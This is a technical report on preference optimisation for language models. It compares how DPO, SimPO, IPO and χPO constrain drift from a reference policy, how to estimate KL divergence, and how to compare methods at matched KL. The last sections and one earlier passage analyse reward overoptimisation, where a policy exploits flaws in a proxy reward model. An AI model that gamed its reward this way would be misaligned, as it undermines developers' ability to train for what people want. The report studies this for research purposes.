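| SimPO | β = 2.5, γ = 0.5 | 40 | 120 |
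| SimPO | β = 2.0, γ = 1.5 | 150 | 250 |

SimPO's β is at least 20 times DPO's, and its gaps are also larger. However, the DPO gaps are changes from the reference policy, while the SimPO gaps are differences under the trained policy alone. If the SFT model already favours the winning response by 60 nats, SimPO with the milder settings is past its 50% point before training starts. If it favours the losing response by 60 nats instead, the policy has to shift by 100 nats to reach that point.

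No single conversion factor between DPO's β and SimPO's β works for a whole dataset, because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. Ignoring SimPO's margin and DPO's reference policy, a SimPO β of 2 acts like a DPO β of 0.1 on 20-token responses but 0.004 on 500-token ones. The best value also varies with the model and data. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO in four setups, it ranged from 0.5 to 2.0.

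### One grid for two methods

Najafi and Fyshe (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, trained models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters with DPO, SimPO and their own method, MMPO. They used β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 throughout. These values are ordinary for DPO, but the largest is a quarter of the lowest value that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. With β = 0.01, a SimPO reward gap of 1 would require a difference of 100 nats per token, so the weight the loss gives each pair would stay almost constant throughout training. The SimPO formula in Najafi and Fyshe's paper also omits the division by length.

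Najafi and Fyshe say they couldn't reproduce SimPO's advantage and that DPO beat it in all their experiments. Their smallest model looks like an exception, with SimPO peaking at about 37% and DPO at 16%. They suggest that the advantage may not extend to small models or to training that updates few parameters. They may be right, but the grid is a simpler explanation that would have to be ruled out first.

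Zero is an even worse coefficient to use for both methods. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) ran DPO and GRPO at β = 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and measured how often the output was correctly formatted. GRPO got the format right every time, even at β = 0, but DPO failed at low values. Without its KL penalty, GRPO still learns from the reward. DPO's loss at β = 0 equals $\log 2$ for every policy, so its gradient is zero and the model cannot learn, unless the implementation departs from the published formula.

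Papers disagree on whether a larger β means more or less restraint. In the standard DPO loss, a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) instead divides the KL divergence by β, so a larger β weakens the penalty. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, uses the standard loss but treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preference data, which is the opposite of its effect at the optimum. That reading has some basis early in training, because DPO's gradient contains a factor of β, although Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels such factors.

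Pollanen's own sweep of Mistral-7B seems to support the usual reading. The final preference margin rose from 1.4 at β = 0.0005 to 8.3 at β = 0.1. But if that margin includes the factor β, as DPO's implicit reward does, the underlying gap in log-ratios fell from 2,800 to 83 nats.

### When one response always wins

Including a reference policy in the loss does not necessarily limit how far the trained policy moves from it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a pair of responses where people always prefer the same one. Fitting this preference exactly requires an infinite reward gap between the two responses, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the regularisation coefficient.

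Preference datasets often record a unanimous choice even though people rarely all agree. Suppose people prefer one response 80% of the time. If three people label the pair, there is a 51% chance that all of them choose that response, and if only one person labels it, the record is always unanimous. DPO's loss on a unanimously labelled pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. This loss keeps falling however large the gap gets, but β affects how soon it flattens. The loss reaches 0.01 at a gap of 46 nats with β = 0.1 and at 9 nats with β = 0.5. SimPO's loss also keeps falling, and its margin only delays the flattening.

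RLHF has the same problem in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the unanimous labels and gives finite scores that the KL penalty can balance. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their remedy changes what the policy maximises. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, and on that scale going from 98% to 99% is worth about as much as going from 50% to 67%. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. In the form that Meng and colleagues used, its loss on a pair is

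$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ is the KL coefficient. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, and overshooting it costs as much as falling short.

IPO's finite target gives τ a definite effect on each pair, which β in DPO lacks when labels are unanimous. However, IPO had a lower length-controlled win rate in chat than DPO in all four setups tested by Meng and colleagues.

### Responses outside the pairs

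Even with a finite target for every pair, the policy can move far from the reference. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO and IPO control only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair. For example, a reference policy might give the winner 40%, the loser 40% and a third response, absent from the data, 20%. One trained policy might change these to 60%, 20% and 20%, and another to 3%, 1% and 96%. Both make the winner three times as likely as the loser, so they have the same DPO loss whatever the value of β, but their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.10 and 1.39 nats.

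The winner's probability has collapsed in the second policy. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* attributes DPO's formatting failures to this kind of drift. DPO adjusts the probabilities of two responses at a time, and the probabilities of all the others change without supervision. GRPO samples from the current policy, so a badly formatted answer that becomes common will appear in training and receive a low reward.

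Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat this as a problem of coverage, because a learned reward is reliable only for text like its training data. To measure how well the data cover a policy π, they use the average density ratio

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it increases only slightly when a rare response becomes common. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, this adds 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 100 to $C(\pi)$. The dataset probably doesn't contain the response, so nothing in the data supports the increase.

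$C(\pi)$ is, up to scaling and a constant, the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues derive χPO by adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty and repeating DPO's derivation. χPO replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of trained to reference probability, and clips the reward gaps. When rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy with both penalties can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly $1+R/\beta$ at most. With the KL penalty alone, the factor can reach $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these factors are 11 and about 22,000.

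They illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 5% each if the dataset has ten pairs. One has reward 1 and the other 0. A fourth response, with reward 0, takes the remaining 40%. There is about a 12% chance that neither rare response appears in the dataset, and the learned reward may then mix them up. At β = 0.1, their formulas give the following results:

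- The KL-regularised policy produces the bad rare response 94% of the time, and its true reward falls to 0.03, against 0.30 for the reference policy.
- The χPO policy produces it 26% of the time, with a true reward of 0.36.

Part of this gap again arises because χPO, with its two penalties, is more restrained at β = 0.1. Raising the KL-regularised method's β to 0.27 brings both policies to the same KL divergence, about 0.63 nats. The KL-regularised method's reward is then 0.29, still lower than χPO's and slightly lower than the reference policy's, so in this example the form of the penalty matters as well as its strength.

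The general guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\bar\pi$. With a suitable β and high probability, the shortfall in true expected reward $J$ satisfies

$$J(\bar\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\bar\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the network can represent, δ the allowed chance of failure and $V$ a bound on the implicit reward gaps. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to constant factors". The only coverage in the bound is that of $\bar\pi$, so the χPO policy is nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. The corresponding bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the class.

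The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences with bounded rewards, a network that can represent the optimal policy, and pairs sampled from the reference policy, so it does not cover datasets of responses written by other models. The factor $e^{2R}$ is also very large even for moderate rewards, so the bound describes how the error scales but gives no usable number. The best β depends on how well the data cover the policy $\bar\pi$. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data, so a better penalty still needs a tuned coefficient.

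### Learning rate, run length and other brakes

If the losses allow such large movements, something else must usually limit them. Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's low measured drift to a small learning rate, varied data and model robustness. They searched learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ separately for each method and trained for one epoch.

Their KL experiment measured divergence on held-out winning responses and varied only β, so it cannot show how much each of these factors contributes. A larger β lowered the divergence for both methods, more sharply for DPO at high values of β. SimPO's divergence probably falls because a larger β shrinks the per-token gap γ/β, which makes the pull fade sooner.

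Training length can matter more than β. Najafi and Fyshe trained models with DPO for five epochs and tested them along the way. At β = 0.01, the win rate of their 1-billion-parameter Llama model against its SFT starting point fell from about 44.7% to 11.8%. At 360 million parameters, the same β gave a win rate of 71.8% after one epoch and 53.2% after five. The loss, the data and β stayed the same, so anyone who stopped that run after one epoch would have reported a higher win rate. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to limit overfitting in DPO, but when it is used, the stopping rule provides part of the restraint that readers attribute to β.

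Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. This restricts the directions in which the effective weights can change, but a change in an allowed direction can still be large. Pollanen used adapters of rank 8 with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, at least 50 times the rates Meng and colleagues searched. A β that suits one of these training setups may be a poor guide for the other.

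Another common way to restrain the model is to add a fine-tuning term on the winning responses, but this doesn't reliably protect its maths ability. Meng and colleagues suggest that the term explains why ORPO kept its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when other methods' scores fell. On Mistral-Base, ORPO scored 42.2%, against 28.1% for the SFT model and 21.8% for DPO. But RRHF, a ranking loss that also has a fine-tuning term, fell to 4.8% in the same setup, while KTO, which has none, reached 38.5%. On Mistral-Instruct, ORPO scored below both the SFT model and DPO. Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a fine-tuning term to DPO does not give their coverage guarantee for general networks, and that the combination fails on an example like the four responses above.

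### What a comparison at fixed β can show

Within one method, when the data, reference policy and training settings are held constant, a sweep of β shows how the coefficient affects results in that setup. The size of this effect varies across published sweeps. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores on Mistral-Base, but that a value as large as 10 worked better in some settings, such as Llama-3-Instruct. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) reports a clear trend for DPO on nursing notes and picks β = 0.05 as the best value. Its perplexities, which measure how poorly a model predicts text, were 14.20, 13.98 and 14.12 for β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The reported spread around each figure was almost 3, much larger than the differences between them, so β appears to have had no detectable effect.

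Pollanen reports the opposite extreme, a narrow band around β = 0.01 in which Mistral-7B passes logic tests that it fails on either side. The logic score, an average over three test questions, was between +0.04 and +0.16 inside the band, except at β = 0.009, where it was −0.06. Much of the band could be noise, because the standard deviation across five random seeds at β = 0.006 was about 0.13. Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly over the same range.

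He also claims that damage from a high β persists after β is lowered. Models trained for 200 steps at a β of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 did worse on logic than models trained for only 200 steps at 0.01. But the first group also trained for twice as long, and without a run of 400 steps at 0.01, we can't tell which difference caused the worse results.

Results that barely change with β can be misleading too. Najafi and Fyshe present MMPO's stability across β as an advantage and credit it mainly to normalisation within each batch. In their code, β multiplies the reference model's log-probabilities, and the next step rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1, which cancels most of β's effect. The rescaled term can shift a response's score by at most 1, while the response's log-probability may be hundreds of nats in magnitude. MMPO is stable because its β has very little effect, so β is easy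 to choose but useless for controlling how far the model drifts from the reference.

Even two versions of PPO with the same KL coefficient can restrain the policy differently. He et al. split a KL penalty with coefficient β, applying a share α to divergence from the initial model and the rest to divergence from the current policy. If training continues until the policy stops changing, the second part vanishes, and their formula for the optimum reduces to the RLHF optimum with coefficient αβ. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that coefficient is 0.05.

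The split-penalty version without clipping beat ordinary PPO in 58.5% of comparisons on a helpfulness task. A weaker lasting penalty could produce such a result by itself. The paper also plots reward against KL divergence, and its versions are ahead there too. This is stronger evidence because it accounts for distance from the reference model.

Comparing two different losses at the same β can show that one complete recipe scored higher at those settings, but not that the loss caused the difference. It also can't show which model moved further, because the same β can weight log-probabilities differently in each loss. At β = 0.5, for example, DPO would weight the summed log-probability of a 200-token response 200 times as heavily as SimPO, which divides the sum by response length.

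## Measuring how far a model has moved from its reference

Since β doesn't determine how far a policy moves, comparing methods by distance requires measuring that distance after training. Papers report several different quantities as "the KL divergence", and these can differ in size and even in sign for the same two models.

### The KL divergence and its substitutes

The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is the reverse KL. It averages over the trained policy's responses, so it is large when the policy often writes text that the reference would rarely write. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, swaps the two policies and averages over the reference policy's responses, so it is large when the trained policy has nearly stopped writing text that the reference often writes. Shenfeld and colleagues' result on forgetting uses the forward KL.

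A toy example made up for this report shows the difference between reverse and forward KL. A prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 under the reference policy and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 after training. The reverse KL is 1.36 nats and the forward KL is 1.15 nats.

A common substitute averages the log-ratio over responses from a dataset. If the winning response in the data is always the first one, this average is $\log(0.10/0.45)=-1.50$, although a true KL divergence is never negative. The average ignores the third response, where the policy moved most of its probability. The substitute can also be too high. If training had produced probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the dataset average would be 0.58 and the reverse KL only 0.31. A larger dataset wouldn't help, because its responses still wouldn't be sampled from the policy.

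Another substitute works token by token. As Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain, the reverse KL for whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences between next-token distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

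Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix, the part of the response before token $t$. The equality holds only if the policy generated the prefixes. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) points out that it fails when they come from a dataset. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of models that learn from a teacher model, states that the reverse KL needs prefixes from the model being trained, that the forward KL needs prefixes from the teacher, and that swapping these sources generally gives neither KL.

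### SimPO's KL figure

Meng and colleagues computed SimPO's KL figure on held-out winning responses, but they don't specify whether they averaged the log-ratio or summed next-token divergences along those responses. The toy case above shows how averaging the log-ratio can give a wrong result. A sum of next-token divergences can't be negative, but it can miss a change entirely. Suppose a policy starts half its responses with "Yes" and half with "No", and training changes only what follows "No", by 10 nats. The reverse KL is 5 nats, but the measured figure is zero if every winning response starts with "Yes".

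The responses also came from an unsuitable source, because the experiment used the Mistral-Base setup, whose preference pairs come from the public UltraFeedback dataset rather than the SFT model. Meng and colleagues also found that a larger margin γ lowers the average log-likelihood of winning responses. Measured by the log-ratio, this would appear as less drift, even though a larger margin sets a larger target gap between the winning and losing responses.

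The figure is therefore weak evidence that a model trained with SimPO stays close to the reference on text it generates itself, which is where the KL penalty in RLHF limits divergence.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

Researchers estimate the reverse KL by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging a function of the probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to each response. Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), which many training libraries follow, compares three such functions. Let $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$ for a sampled response. The table gives his results for two pairs of normal distributions, with the bias and standard deviation of a single-sample estimate as multiples of the true KL.

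| Estimator | Formula | Bias, KL = 0.005 | SD, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | SD, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log\rho$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | $\rho-1-\log\rho$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

The plain log-ratio, k1, is right on average but noisy, because many samples give negative values. Squaring it removes the negative values but introduces a bias that grows with the divergence. The k3 estimator instead adds $\rho-1$ to k1. Since $\rho$ averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples, this doesn't change the mean, and it makes every value non-negative because $\log\rho\le\rho-1$.

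The advantage of k3 over k1 shrinks as the KL grows. To estimate a KL of 0.005 with a standard error of 10%, k1 needs 40,000 samples and k3 needs about 200. At a KL of 0.5, k1 needs 400 and k3 needs about 290.

For whole responses from a language model, k3 can be much less precise than k1. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews and measured its drift on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, k1 gave an average of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16 across repetitions, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Scaling the term that k3 adds to k1 by its best coefficient instead of 1 removed the excess variance, but the resulting estimator was no more precise than k1.

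The problem comes from responses that the reference policy often gives and the trained policy hardly ever does, such as negative reviews here. Suppose the reference gives a response 10% of the time and the trained policy gives it once in 100,000, so that ρ is 10,000. The response will probably not appear among 1,000 samples, and the k3 estimate will then be about 0.1 nats too low. If it appears once, it adds 10 nats to the k3 estimate but changes the k1 estimate by less than 0.01. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but missing these rare values would also produce a shortfall.

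Their own estimator uses Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique. It samples responses as before, but at each position it computes the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, whereas k1 uses only the token the policy sampled. The estimate is unbiased and never negative. In their experiment its standard deviation was 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples as k1. The extra computation is modest because the models already produce the full next-token distributions.

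Amini and colleagues also used the method in RLHF training and found that results varied less between runs. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) also tried it in training but reports no measurable gain for the added complexity. That result concerns gradients in one setting, whereas the method's lower variance in measuring KL is proven. The method looks like the better default for a final KL figure.

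All these estimators need samples from the right policy. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes k3 per token, the result on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but estimates neither KL divergence. In the toy case, the true value is 1.36. On the winning response, the log-ratio gave −1.50 and k3 gives 2.00, which is harder to spot as an error because a positive value is plausible.

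### Why the training log is not enough

Training code often computes a KL estimate at every step, but the last one may not be suitable to report, because an estimator that works well as a penalty can measure the divergence poorly, and vice versa.

Changing the policy changes both the value of each sample and which samples appear. Differentiating a KL estimator in the loss captures only the first effect. For k1, Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is zero on average, so the penalty adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested k1 in the loss at four coefficients, and training became unstable at two of them for Qwen2.5-7B and at three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

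When k3 is used in the loss and a response is a single choice, its gradient is that of the forward KL, so the policy converges to a different optimum. (For sequences, Tang and Munos show that the gradient isn't that of any standard sequence-level divergence.) In the earlier example with two responses, where the reference policy gave the better one 10% of the time, the intended optimum at β = 1 gives it 23% of the time. The forward-KL optimum gives it 32% of the time, by Tang and Munos's formula. At β = 0.1, the intended optimum gives it more than 99.9% of the time and the forward-KL optimum 91%. The order reverses, so rescaling β by a fixed factor would not make the two penalties equivalent.

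The k2 estimator has the opposite problem, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives: its value is wrong but its token-level gradient is right. A developer may therefore sensibly train with k2 and log a KL that is too high. In the toy case, k2 averages 1.96 instead of 1.36. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a combined estimator that takes its value from k3 and its gradient from k2. If the logged samples come from a slightly older version of the policy and there is no correction for the difference, even k1 no longer averages to the current policy's KL. Sampling fresh responses from the final checkpoint avoids these problems.

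### The formula for best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It trains nothing, but it still defines a policy with a KL divergence from the reference, and researchers usually take that divergence from a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ it gives $2.77-0.94=1.84$ nats.

The derivation ranks responses by reward. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no single response is common, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the highest of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The formula is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density.

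Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the better outcome's probability, so the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, for any $n$. At $n=16$ the formula gives more than twice that limit.

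The error is small when the same response rarely appears twice among the $n$ draws. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues bound the error by $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $n=16$ and δ at one in 100,000, the bound is about 0.005 nats, so the formula is probably accurate enough for long chat answers. It can be badly off for short answers or multiple choice, and for those cases they propose an estimator based on the reference probability of the chosen response, which gives 0.69 in the two-outcome example.

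Their analysis assumes that no two responses have the same reward. Rewards that only mark answers as right or wrong break this assumption, even when every response is rare. If half the reference policy's answers are correct and best-of-n picks at random among the correct ones, its divergence is again at most 0.69 nats. Using the formula in this case would make best-of-n's KL divergence look far larger for its reward than it is.

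### Response length and sampling temperature

The next-token divergences add up over a response, so longer responses tend to have a larger total. At 0.02 nats per token, the total is 4 nats over 200 tokens and 8 over 400. This affects comparisons between methods that produce responses of different lengths. Meng and colleagues report that responses from CPO, one of their baselines, were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

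There are two ways to correct for length, and they can give different results. Suppose a policy writes 50 tokens half the time and 500 tokens otherwise, and each response contributes 10 nats. Dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.036 nats per token, while dividing each response's nats by its own length and then averaging gives 0.11. Multiplying the second figure by the mean length of 275 tokens gives a divergence of about 30 nats instead of the actual 10. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* makes the same point about its own training loss, which divides by each response's length and therefore isn't a constant multiple of the sequence-level KL.

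Capping responses at, say, 1,024 tokens gives a lower bound on the full divergence, because every term in the sum is non-negative. The missing part is largest for the method that writes the longest responses.

Temperature, the setting that makes sampling more or less random, raises the question of which policy is being measured. At temperature 0.5, a model in the toy case samples each response in proportion to its probability squared. The same two models then give four different figures:

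| Responses sampled from | Probabilities in the log-ratio | Result (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at temperature 1 | Both at temperature 1 | 1.36 |
| Policy at temperature 0.5 | Both at temperature 1 | 1.97 |
| Policy at temperature 0.5 | Policy at 0.5, reference at 1 | 2.10 |
| Policy at temperature 0.5 | Both at 0.5 | 3.48 |

The 1.97 comes from reusing low-temperature benchmark responses with ordinary log-probabilities, and it isn't a KL divergence between any two policies. The other three values are KL divergences. The first matches the usual training objective and is the obvious choice for comparing losses. The last measures how far apart the two models' outputs are when both run at the lower temperature. In longer responses, temperature acts on each token separately, but the same distinctions apply.

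### Equal divergence, different changes

A single KL value doesn't show how a policy has changed. Suppose a reference policy spreads its probability over many responses. One trained policy drops the worse half, measured by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest. Another raises one response from a probability of one in 10,000 to about 11.4% and scales all the others down slightly. Both have a reverse KL of 0.69 nats. The first policy might be a careful improvement, while the second has learned to repeat a stock response or exploit a flaw in the reward model.

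The forward KL distinguishes the two policies, since it is infinite for the first and 0.12 for the second. It is also related to reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the reward gain of the optimal KL-regularised policy is exactly β times the sum of the forward and reverse KL. In the two-response example at β = 1, the forward and reverse KL are 0.06 and 0.07 nats, and the expected reward rises by 0.13. Policies that aren't optimal can have the same KL but quite different reward gains. On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n achieved higher reward than PPO or GRPO at the same divergence.

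The average over prompts hides variation as well. A policy with an average KL of 1 nat may have moved 1 nat on every prompt, or 10 nats on a tenth of them and not at all on the rest. Within a response, the change may be concentrated in a few tokens or spread across all of them. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) studies this by mixing the models from before and after reinforcement learning, switching from one to the other only at tokens where their divergence exceeds a threshold ε. The mixed policy's total divergence from the model it switches to is at most ε times the expected number of positions where it didn't switch. With a threshold of 0.001 and 500 such positions, the bound is half a nat, so changes too small to notice at any one token can add up.

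### Choosing the reference for a one-stage method

ORPO's original one-stage recipe has no SFT checkpoint to measure from, and each possible reference answers a different question.

Measuring from the pretrained model gives the full distance that an ORPO model has moved in training. Most of that distance may come from learning to answer questions at all, which a DPO model did before its preference training began. Measuring a DPO model from its SFT checkpoint and an ORPO model from the pretrained one would therefore count this learning in ORPO's distance but not in DPO's.

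Subtracting the SFT stage's KL divergence doesn't solve this, because KL divergences don't generally add up across training stages. Suppose a pretrained model gives two responses equal probability, an SFT model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and a preference-trained model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The preference-trained model's KL divergence from the pretrained model is 0.64 nats and the SFT model's is 0.37, a difference of 0.27. But the preference-trained model's KL divergence from the SFT model is 0.07 nats.

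Another option is to measure every model from the SFT checkpoint that the other methods used. This puts the distances on one scale, but the ORPO model didn't start from that checkpoint, so its distance doesn't show how far preference training moved it. Starting ORPO from that checkpoint, as Meng and colleagues did, makes the distances comparable but gives up the one-stage recipe. To isolate the effect of ORPO's odds term in the original recipe, one could run it again with λ = 0, which is ordinary fine-tuning on the winning responses, and measure the full ORPO model's distance from the resulting model. The shared SFT checkpoint is the cleanest starting point for comparing losses. If whole recipes are being compared, the only common origin is the pretrained model, and distances from it include the effect of SFT for both methods.

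The reference can be unclear even when a method has a starting checkpoint. In their Instruct setups, Meng and colleagues started from released chat models and called them SFT models for simplicity. They note that it is unclear whether those models had been through only supervised fine-tuning or a full RLHF pipeline. A model can have a small KL from such a checkpoint but a large KL from an earlier SFT model that the checkpoint was trained from.

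### What a paper has to report

A reader can use a KL figure only if the paper gives:

- the exact reference checkpoint, and whether it stayed fixed during training
- the direction of the divergence and its unit, with the total per response and the mean response length if the headline figure is per token
- the prompts, and which model wrote the responses on them
- the sampling temperature, any truncation of the token probabilities, and the length cap
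- the estimator, the number of samples, and a standard error that treats prompts as the unit of sampling

The standard error gets too little attention. In Amini and colleagues' experiment, k1 had a spread of 0.16 nats with 512 prompts. With 50 prompts, response sampling alone would raise that to about 0.5 nats, and the choice of prompts would add further error, so a 0.5-nat difference between two methods would mean little. Releasing the sampled responses with both models' log-probabilities would let readers recompute k1 or k3 and see which prompts account for the movement.

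## Comparing methods at equal KL divergence

One training run produces one policy, with one reward and one KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a DPO model has a reward of 1.0 at 5 nats and a SimPO model has a reward of 1.3 at 12 nats. We can't tell how much of the difference in reward comes from the loss and how much from the extra divergence without knowing DPO's reward at 12 nats or SimPO's at 5. Researchers therefore train each method at many settings and plot reward against KL divergence.

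### Drawing a curve for each method

A matched-KL comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose one reference checkpoint, start every run from it, and set aside prompts that no run trains on.
2. Train each method over a range of settings, saving checkpoints along the way.
3. Sample fresh responses from every saved policy at the same temperature, and estimate its KL divergence from the reference.
4. Score those responses with a single reward that no method trained on.
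5. Plot reward against KL, and for each method draw the highest reward it reached at or below each distance.

Choosing the best-scoring policies favours lucky policies as well as good ones. If scores contain random noise, the best of 50 equally good policies will score about one standard deviation of that noise higher than the best of 5. A method with ten times as many runs therefore gets a higher curve even if its policies are no better. Choosing the best policies on one set of prompts and scoring them again on another removes part of this advantage.

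Saved checkpoints are the way to get scores at a range of KL values with the least compute, because every run starts at zero KL and moves away from it during training. However, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run may well score lower than a short run that ends at the same KL. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of training, and the checkpoint was saved before that happened.

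### Reading the curves

One policy dominates another if it has a higher reward at the same or a smaller KL divergence. One method dominates another over a range of KL values if its curve of reward against KL is higher throughout that range. If the curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the choice between them depends on how much KL divergence is acceptable.

If one model gets a higher reward than another at a smaller KL divergence, that doesn't necessarily mean its training method is better. For example, a DPO model might beat a SimPO model on both measures, but SimPO with a different learning rate might produce a model that beats the DPO model.

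Mixing a trained model with the reference policy can show that another method's result is weak. Suppose the model gains an average of 2 units of reward over the reference at a KL divergence of 10 nats. A mixture that uses the model or the reference with equal probability for each response gains 1 unit on average, and its KL divergence is at most 5 nats because KL divergence is convex. Another method that gains 0.9 units at 5 nats is therefore worse than this mixture, which needs no further training.

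The reward–KL frontier, which is the highest reward any policy can reach at each KL divergence from the reference policy, flattens as KL grows. Matching KL precisely therefore matters most for models close to the reference. The frontier's slope at any point equals the β of the optimal policy there, so an error of half a nat in the measured KL shifts the comparison by about 0.05 units of reward where β is 0.1, but by a full unit closer to the reference, where β might be 2.

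### The first frontier plot

Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence in the original DPO paper. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and used an existing sentiment classifier both to label preference pairs and to score the results, so they knew the true reward. Across 22 runs they varied each method's settings, including four values of β for DPO and four target KL values for PPO, and they measured reward and KL every 100 steps. DPO's curve was above PPO's throughout, and even above that of a PPO variant trained directly on the classifier's scores.

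That variant of PPO fell short because of its implementation or tuning, since neither a bad reward model nor a worse objective can explain the gap. A perfect optimiser with access to the true reward would have been on the frontier, where DPO could at best have tied with it. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on a small task in 2023, but weaker evidence about what a well-tuned PPO could do.

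### Overoptimisation

On the sentiment task, the same classifier labelled the data and scored the models. Ordinary preference training has only a proxy for what people want, so output quality can start to fall as KL divergence increases.

In an invented example, the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time, a good answer 9.9% of the time, and a response that exploits a flaw in the proxy reward 0.1% of the time. The proxy rewards for these responses are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and the true (gold) rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The table gives the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective on the proxy.

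| β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 4.18 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

The proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats and then collapses. Better optimisation wouldn't help, because every row is already an exact optimum.

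Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general formula for this loss, in which an error in the proxy reward appears as the factor $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$. In the example, the proxy overrates the exploit by 3, so the factor is about 5,000 at β = 0.35 and about 10 trillion at β = 0.1.

A reward model can fit its data perfectly and still have a large error. Suppose labellers compare worked solutions only with other worked solutions, and direct answers only with other direct answers. These comparisons determine the relative rewards within each group, but not the difference between the groups. If the reward model overrates one group, a policy can increase its reward by moving all its probability to that group, and no recorded preference contradicts the error. DPO has the same weakness on such data, because its implicit reward fits the same comparisons.

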